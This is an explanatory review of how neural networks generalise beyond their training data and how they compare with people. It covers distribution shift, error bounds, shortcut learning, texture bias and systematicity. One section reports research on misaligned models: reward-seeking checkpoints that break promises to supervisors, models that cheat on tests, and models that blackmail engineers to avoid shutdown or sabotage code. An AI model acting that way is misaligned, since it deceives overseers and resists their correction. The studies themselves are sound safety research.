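# Whether neural networks can generalise beyond their training data, and how they compare with people

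## What counts as a situation unlike the training data

In machine learning, a system generalises when it correctly handles cases that were not in its training data. Neural networks, the systems behind current chatbots, translation and image recognition, clearly do this to some degree. Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends, and about whether people, who also learn from limited experience, generalise differently or just better. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about what "unlike the training data" means. The phrase can describe a photograph from a new camera, a sentence nobody has written before, a sum with more digits than usual or a theorem nobody has proved.

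### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training uses examples whose right answers are known. For each batch of examples, a program computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and uses calculus to work out which small change to each weight would lower it. The program makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch, often for millions of rounds. The network develops its rule for recognising a cat, for example, as a by-product of making the loss small on those particular examples, without anyone writing the rule in.

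Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through several kinds of training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the network usually predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning changes the weights further using a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In-context learning does not change the weights. Instead, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

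### Three ways for the world to change

Theorists treat the training examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Ordinary generalisation is good performance on new draws from that distribution, while out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on draws from a different one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes the error in a new setting as the error under the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. Classical learning theory deals with the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it was drawn from. Limiting the added term requires an assumption about how the training and new distributions are related.

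Take a network that reads chest X-rays from one hospital and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. It then moves to a second hospital.

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change, but the same image still points to the same diagnosis with the same probability. The second hospital might have older patients, so that more of its images contain pacemakers and worn spines.
- **Label shift.** The diseases become more or less common, while each disease goes on looking as it did. This happens in an epidemic.
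- **Concept shift.** The link between image and diagnosis changes. The second hospital's doctors might use a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that an identical image gets a different label.

Label shift is easy to underrate because no single image looks odd. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the probability that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 30%, that probability rises to 77%, and a network tuned to the old share will miss cases.

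Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. More of the older patients, for example, will have heart failure, which can cast shadows much like those of pneumonia. The relation between image and diagnosis then changes along with the mix of images. The network may also have relied on a shortcut, a feature such as the first hospital's stamp on the film, that predicts the answer only in the training data.

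### Rare cases and impossible ones

The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives nonzero probability. If one training image in 10,000 comes from a portable scanner, a million training images will include about a hundred such images, and a hospital that uses only portable scanners can give those hundred extra weight. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) recovers this reweighting as a special case of a more general bound, provided that the training support contains the new cases and the labelling rule is the same for both the training data and the new cases.

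Reweighting cannot help with a scanner that came on the market after data collection ended. Its images had zero probability of appearing in the training data, and ten million more images from the old scanners would not include one. Zhao points out that a predictor can be perfect on everything in training and arbitrary on cases outside the support, unless one assumes some relation between the two. The network may still do well on the new scanner, but that would be because of how it extends what it learned, since the training data included no images from that scanner.

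### A bound on the error, and where it gives out

It would be useful to have a formula that turned the size of a shift into a limit on the damage. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, offer one (this is a different Zhao from the monograph's author). Let the loss on any case lie between 0 and B, and let n be the number of training examples. Then, they state, with probability at least 1 − δ:

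test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × TV + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Risk means average loss, measured over the new distribution on the left side and over the training sample on the right. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when their supports do not overlap. The last term accounts for chance variation in the sample.

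If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B = 1 and the risk is the error rate. With 10,000 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.012. At a distance of 0.05, the bound limits the test error to about 11%, which is informative. The limit rises to 101% at a distance of 0.5 and 201% when the supports are disjoint (distance 1), and neither is informative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The factor of 2 makes the bound looser than necessary, since for a loss between 0 and B the average losses on the two distributions can differ by at most B times the distance. But even the tighter bound reaches B at distance 1, where it adds nothing to the assumption that the loss cannot exceed B.

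So the formula gives no information in the cases in dispute. It also gives only an upper bound on error. That bound can rise with distance while the error itself stays at zero, which means any claim that networks get worse as the distance grows has to rest on experiments, such as those that Zhao and colleagues ran on multi-step reasoning.

Total variation can also be large when the difference between two sets of data is imperceptible. Suppose every pixel in the training photographs has an even brightness value and every pixel in the test photographs has an odd one. No person could see the difference, yet the distance is 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces bounds of this type to work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2007 and 2010, who recognised the problem themselves. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020)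 explains that the simple bound is over-pessimistic because it ignores which functions the learner can represent. The measure Ben-David's group proposed instead takes every pair of functions available to the learner, compares how often the two disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones, and uses the largest difference. If none of those functions can exploit the difference between odd and even brightness, the distance stays small. The new bound also needs an extra term for how well any single function could serve both settings. Nobody can measure that term without labelled cases from the new setting, so in practice researchers have to make an assumption about it.

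The sampling term has a separate fault, which matters even when the data distribution stays the same. Zhao and colleagues derive the term from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality applies to a function fixed before the sample is drawn, but training uses the sample to choose a function that does well on it.

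Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. A network of the Inception design still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. New images with equally random labels come from the same distribution as the training data, so the distance in the bound is 0. The training error is also 0, and with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the sampling term is about 0.005. The bound therefore puts the test error at 0.5% or less, when the true figure is 90%. So the theorem is false if the network was trained on the same sample used to measure its training risk. It becomes true if the "training risk" is the error on n separate examples not used in training.

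Zhao's monograph sets out the standard fix, which requires the inequality to hold for every function the learner might have chosen. This adds the logarithm of the number of such functions under the square root. The Inception network had 1,649,402 weights. If each takes up 32 bits, the square-root term comes to about 19, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet when trained on the true labels, without added measures to prevent overfitting, the same design got 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Counting the functions a network could represent therefore does not explain why real networks generalise even in the ordinary sense.

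### Between the examples and beyond them

Critics of neural networks often use older terms, saying that networks interpolate between examples and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this view with a strict definition of interpolation. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

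In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. If points are spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions, d, a new point is likely to land in the hull only if the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100 that is some 11 trillion, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also looked at a trained network's internal representation of photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. When they kept 10 randomly chosen dimensions of that representation, 90% of test images fell inside the hull. With 20 dimensions 26% did, and with 30 only 1% did. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies close to its boundary, an explanation that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives. In the simple case of a circle, where every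 point lies on the boundary, a new point is always outside the hull of the points already there.

These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and networks classify them well. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that deployed models extrapolate all the time, but also that the hull is a poor guide to performance and the field needs a better definition of extrapolation. The second conclusion somewhat weakens the first, which relies on the hull to define extrapolation.

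Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had looked in the wrong space. He trained a second network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer of small image classifiers, which had 128 units, into a few numbers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. With 16 numbers about half did, which let him test whether being inside the hull predicted errors better than a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted errors better and more reliably.

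So the same test image can be inside or outside the training data depending on the coordinates. Distance from the training data seems more useful, but Bonnasse-Gahot measured it in spaces the network had learned, where two images are close because the network represents them similarly. That distance may help predict the network's errors, but it can't be used to define novelty before training, or to define it in the same way for a person and a network.

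### New sentences, and models that have read the internet

Whether a new sentence falls outside the training distribution depends on how that distribution is defined. "The accordion apologised to the tax inspector" contains only common words but is probably new. Its probability was zero if the distribution is the list of sentences actually in the corpus, and tiny but positive if it is whatever English speakers might write. The corpus is a sample under either definition, so we can't use it to determine which is right.

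Total variation assigns the same distance from the training data, 1, to a test made up only of combinations that the training process could never produce and to a test in an unknown alphabet. Researchers who study new combinations therefore have to consider the parts as well. Zhao and colleagues, for example, score the novelty of a task by counting unfamiliar symbols and unfamiliar operations, and add a separate amount if only the combination of operations is new. Correctly handling new combinations of parts that were each in the training data is called compositional generalisation.

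*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly OOD data are hard to define for models pretrained on most of the public internet. In practice, almost no topic or style is certain to be absent from the training data, and companies seldom publish the full training set. A claim that something is outside the training data also needs to specify the stage of training, because each stage has its own distribution. A puzzle may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning examples but ordinary compared with the pretraining text. In RL, the examples come from the model's own attempts, so the distribution shifts as the model changes.

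Contamination, where test items or close copies of them are in the training data, makes this worse. Public tests are posted on the web, and Zhao and colleagues point out that developers train on all the data they can get, including benchmarks. A model may then answer correctly from memory. Even when the training text is available to search, looking for exact matches will not catch a paraphrase, a translation or the same problem with different numbers.

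One response is to build a small artificial world and train a model in it from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by an earlier language model and presumably free of typos. A network that learns from it letter by letter has seen essentially no misspelt words, so adding typos to a chosen share of the words creates a shift of known size. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler world, made of short strings of letters and a few operations on them, such as moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. They know exactly which letters, operations and combinations the model has seen.

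Using only letter strings lets researchers be certain that a test is new to the model, but it makes the experiment less realistic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings may lack the richness and ambiguity of natural language. A model trained only on such strings also didn't learn general habits from varied text, so its failures may not carry over to one that did.

### Why the data never settle the new cases

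Suppose the data are three points, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 giving outputs 1, 2 and 3. The obvious rule is y = x, but y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all three points perfectly for every value of c. For the input 4 it gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. The same method works with more points if the product has a factor for each one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states generally that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many rules.

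Something other than the data must therefore determine which generalisation a learner adopts, and this is called inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses a passage in which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense does not imply a fault. A learner without it could only repeat the examples. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the preparation of the data.

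A good bias can guide predictions even in a direction in which the data never varied. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers how to predict values at points off a line when all the data lie on it. His example is the curve cos √(x² + 400), which infinitely many surfaces contain. Replacing 400 with y² gives one of them, cos √(x² + y²), a circular ripple that is simpler than the curve itself. Ord conjectures that this surface is the best answer, or tied for best with its mirror image. A preference for simplicity favours it, but the points on the line cannot show whether that preference is right, because that depends on the world.

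The "no free lunch" theorems show that, without strong assumptions, no single algorithm can do well on all problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks can still do well on the problems people care about, because those problems share a good deal of structure and the networks' biases happen to match it. How good that match is, and where it fails, is an empirical question.

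People are in the same position. Mitchell wrote about machines, but the argument goes back at least to David Hume, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* notes that it applies to anything that reasons from instances to a rule. Ord gives the example of a photograph of a tree in autumn. The photograph shows a single instant and does not determine what happens next, yet everyone expects the leaves to fall rather than rise and reattach themselves. He attributes that expectation partly to evolution and partly to a lifetime of watching things move.

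## When the training data fit more than one rule

In real data, competing rules usually arise because two ordinary features occur together in the training examples, so a rule based on either one gives the right answers. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a network can lower its loss by learning to detect either cows or grass. Testing it on new photographs from the same collection would not reveal which it has learned.

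The grass is a shortcut, like the stamp on the first hospital's X-rays, and it fails on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures. One pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Another network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Camera angle can also create a shortcut. If every chair in the training photographs stands upright, the rule "four legs pointing down" works as well on those photographs as a better rule would, but it fails on a chair that has been tipped over.

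### Two rules with the same loss

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller.

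A calculation with two weights shows how training can settle on one of several equally good rules. Let the right answer, y, be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Suppose the learner receives two numbers for each picture: a shape signal equal to y and a position signal equal to 3y. The position signal is stronger, as it might be if position were easier to read from the pixels. The learner computes

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × position

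and answers "star" if the score is positive. On every training picture the score equals (w₁ + 3w₂)y, so the loss depends only on w₁ + 3w₂. The weights (10, 0), which ignore position, therefore have exactly the same loss as the weights (1, 3).

Training that starts with both weights at zero will reach the second pair. A small change in w₂ moves the score three times as far as the same change in w₁, so each training step changes w₂ three times as much, and the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3. A star in a moon's usual position has a shape signal of +1 and a position signal of −3. The weights (1, 3) give it a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and the answer "moon", while (10, 0) would have given +10 and "star". Training pictures that break the usual arrangement would help, but if they make up only 5% of the training set, a rule based only on position is still right for the other 95%.

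Real networks have many layers and must construct their own features, so the sum gives only a rough picture of what happens in them. Which rules are easy to learn also depends on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used the position shortcut. They trace the wider problem to the task. A classifier only has to tell categories apart, so any feature that does this is enough, and the loss does not reward learning the other features that define a cow. Larger datasets do not remove the problem, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

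### Texture and shape

The best-known experiment on image shortcuts used pictures in which an object's shape conflicted with its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in 16 categories. Four standard networks had classified all the source images correctly, so unfamiliar objects could not explain the results. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to cut short further processing, and then chose a category. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

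Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

The researchers then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The architecture could learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet rarely required it. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat, had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted pictures, that fell to 10%. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also transferred better. By the same top-five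 measure, it scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on repainted pictures.

The 2018 experiments also compared networks with people on distorted pictures, with added noise, reduced contrast or some of the detail filtered out. The network trained on repainted pictures beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion and matched or beat people on some, although it had trained on none of them. It did worse on blurred pictures, possibly because paintings contain so much fine detail. These results are out of date as a measure of what networks can do, because the four designs date from 2012 to 2015 and image models trained on web-scale data cope much better with distortion. They are still good evidence that changing the training data can change which feature a network uses.

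*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, and that using language to guide their training makes them rely markedly more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn what whole images look like, rely much more on shape than traditional classifiers do. This fits the explanation that a classifier can learn just the first feature it finds that separates its categories. The preference varied a good deal between kinds of object.

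*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises this test. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When Kim's group allowed only the test's own categories, the first choice was the correct shape for 20% of the pictures and the correct texture for 30%, averaged over many convolutional networks. When the group allowed all the labels the networks had learned, the figures were 4% and 21%. The shape scores computed from those averages are 0.40 and 0.16.

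Many of the pictures were also hard for people to read. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 volunteers to identify the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the human preference for shape in 2018 may therefore have arisen because people had trouble identifying the textures. A network's shape score can also rise without the network learning anything new about shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background of the test pictures raised an ordinary network's score as much as retraining it on repainted images did.

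Kim's group built a cleaner test, with separate pictures for shape and texture and object categories that people recognise easily. The convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This gap is only a rough guide because the shape and texture pictures use different categories, but it is in the same direction as the original result. The texture preference seems real in networks trained only on ImageNet, but the 2018 percentages are a poor measure of its size.

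### Answering without the picture

Models that take both pictures and text have another possible shortcut, the wording of the question. If the wording often gives away the answer, a model can score well in training and on tests while making little use of the picture. Testing the model without the pictures shows how much its score depends on them.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, and gave them to leading models from late 2025 without any pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

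The researchers also ran six established tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Guessing inflates those percentages. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 70% with the scans could score 50% without them by guessing, which is 71% of its normal accuracy. MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, is more informative because each question has five possible answers, so guessing would score only 20%. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them. Gemini 3 Pro got 32% without them and 68.8% with them, so more than half of its score depended on seeing the images.

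In a stronger demonstration, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, which nobody would learn from reading X-rays.

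To find questions that can be answered without the image, testers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 generally did worse under that instruction than when the researchers left the image out without saying so, so this check can miss some of those questions. The remedy in *Mirage* removes too many. It deletes every question that any of the candidate models answers correctly without the image, which removed 77% of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by chance on 49% of the questions. The results from Asadi and colleagues show that a high score on an image-based test is weak evidence that a model used the images, though they do not claim that models never use them.

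### The coin and the grader

A system that acts can also learn a rule that works in training but leads to unintended behaviour afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a well-known case from 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used RL to train an agent on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right worked just as well as looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level without collecting it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent was still good at getting past obstacles, but it used that skill to pursue a goal its designers hadn't intended.

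Training language models by RL creates a similar ambiguity that is harder to remove. A good automatic grader gives high scores for what the user wanted, so a model that has learned to help the user and one that has learned to get high scores behave the same way. The game's designers could fix their problem by moving the coin during training, but RL always needs some kind of score, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will do well on any new example developers add.

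Højmark's group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing what a model believed. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one RL run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded code with single quotation marks while users preferred double ones, and the other version's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers chose trivial matters of style so that neither option would be better in itself. They described both parties' preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one, models inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing.

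They measured the effect of the swap as

gap = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for)

where R is the share of programs written in a given style and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of zero means the swap made no difference, and a positive gap means the model sided with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during RL, whether the grader's rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other and left the grader out, the gap changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

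The method gave a more worrying result when the choice was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. A checkpoint from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Swapping the roles changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. The late checkpoint often spelled out the choice in its chain of thought.

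This was one training run of one family of models, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the measurement is imperfect. To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a chosen party. The method correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The version trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. So a change in the measurement during training is better evidence than its level at any one point. A second check supports this, using a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on programming tests when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one choice of coding style, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original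 model.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when the examples also included good reasoning. Tests in 2025 had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned well about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

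The researchers got the same improvement from a very different set of examples, in which the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This set held 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the large set of test-like transcripts. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on test-like cases had not produced a comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like cases.

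One explanation is that the test-like transcripts fit two rules, "behave well" and "behave well in scenes like this one", while advice about a copyright dispute, for example, fits only the first. But the two sets of examples also differed in quality. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Good reasoning in the examples seems to matter at least as much as how far they are from the test.

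A model's earlier training also affects which rule it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, meaning training intended to make them behave as their developers want. The models ended up with different values because they had previously trained on documents describing different ideals for an AI's behaviour. The starting point has a similar effect on the two-weight learner. If it starts with some weight on shape, at (7, 0) instead of (0, 0), the same data take it to (7.3, 0.9) by the time w₁ + 3w₂ reaches 10, and the final loss is the same as before. Its score for a star in a moon's position is then 7.3 − 2.7 = 4.6, so it correctly answers "star".

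It is hard to predict how widely a model will apply what it learns in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts an experiment in which bad behaviour spread almost everywhere with one in which it stayed largely within graded tasks. In the first, in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In the second, in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but it was no more willing than the ordinary model to help with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

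In December, Anthropic's interpretability team thought that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is a judgement without a failure rate, but the team sees a lot of evidence from inside the company. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, add four newer kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Tests still give developers some information about real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on the tests tended to do better in real use as well, although models that often reasoned about how they were being tested heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

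### People take shortcuts too

Animals and people also learn rules that fit their training but fail elsewhere. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story is a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, but the review also cites research on students, which found that rote learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams. A student who learns this way has found a rule that fits the exam, much as the text-only model did with its X-ray questions. People also often fail to transfer what they know to new problems.

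Context affects human vision as well. People recognise an object faster in its usual setting, though Geirhos and colleagues report that losing the setting affects people's answers much less than a network's. *Shape vs. Context* (2026) compared people with GPT and Gemini models on handwritten-style characters that could be read as Japanese "so" or "n", which look nearly alike. In words that favoured "n", people mostly read "n" and occasionally "so", while Gemini answered "n" almost every time. Relying on the surrounding word is sensible here because the character alone is ambiguous.

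People and networks both take shortcuts, but they can rely on different features. Given the picture of a cat with elephant skin, people and the networks of 2018 could give different answers because people relied on shape and the networks on texture. "Cat" is the right answer only because people decided that the categories should follow shape, but the surface would be a better guide for telling real apples from wax ones.

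## The argument that neural networks cannot recombine what they know

A network that has learned the right features still has to combine them in ways that never occurred in its training data. People do this easily with language. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the postman" also understands "the postman chased the dog", even though it describes a much rarer event. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain this ability, and researchers still design tests around their argument.

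The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a neural network. They defended the older theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, much as a computer program does. They were asking what kind of system the mind is, but participants in the debate have often confused this with the separate question of whether a particular network gives the right answers on new combinations.

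### Thoughts that come in families

Systematicity means that the ability to handle one combination of parts comes with the ability to handle related combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained it by contrasting knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

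The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. An adequate theory of the mind has to explain why. It is not enough for the theory to allow systematic minds if it allows unsystematic ones just as easily.
3. Symbol systems provide the explanation. If the first thought consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, and a rule lets either person fill either position, the same symbols and the same rule also produce the second thought.
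4. Neural networks provide no explanation unless they implement a symbol system, and in that case the symbol system does the explaining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level that psychology studies. They accepted that the brain could be a network that runs a symbol system, as transistors run a program.

Suppose a language has ten names and five verbs, and every sentence is a name, a verb and a name. That makes 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences, and a speaker who knows the 15 words and the one rule understands them all. If speakers instead had to learn each sentence separately, as from a phrase book, a speaker might understand any of 2^500 sets of sentences, and nearly all of those sets would have gaps.

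In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, a unit or a pattern of activity stood for a whole thought, and the links between thoughts depended on what had occurred together in training. Such a network was like a person who knows a language only from a phrase book. It might infer P from "P and Q and R" but be unable to infer it from "P and Q".

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody understands a sentence a million words long, so this argument requires ignoring limits of memory and time, which many connectionists refused to do. The argument from systematicity doesn't require ignoring those limits, which is why they relied on it more.

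### Can be systematic or must be

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic. A designer could add a unit for "the girl loves John" to every network that has one for "John loves the girl". But they objected that nothing in the theory required this. Queloz (2025) notes in *Explainability Through Systematicity* that Fodor later explicitly required the theory to make systematicity a matter of natural law.

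A perfect test score is evidence that a network can be systematic, at least on cases like those in the test, but it does not show that every network with the same architecture must be. A single failure shows that the architecture does not guarantee systematicity, though another network with that architecture might still succeed.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a problem for connectionism as a psychological theory, but it does not stop a network from generalising well, because a network that had learned to implement a symbol system would be able to recombine what it knows.

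### Objections to each step

The claim that thought is systematic has always had critics. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to grammatical sentences that hardly anyone can follow, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to memory, since people have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat".

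Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people and language models both let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of logical validity. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds better than "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects", though both have the same invalid form. One can reply that people have the ability to judge an argument by its form alone and sometimes fail to use it. But that reply makes systematicity harder to test, and someone defending a network can say the same about the network.

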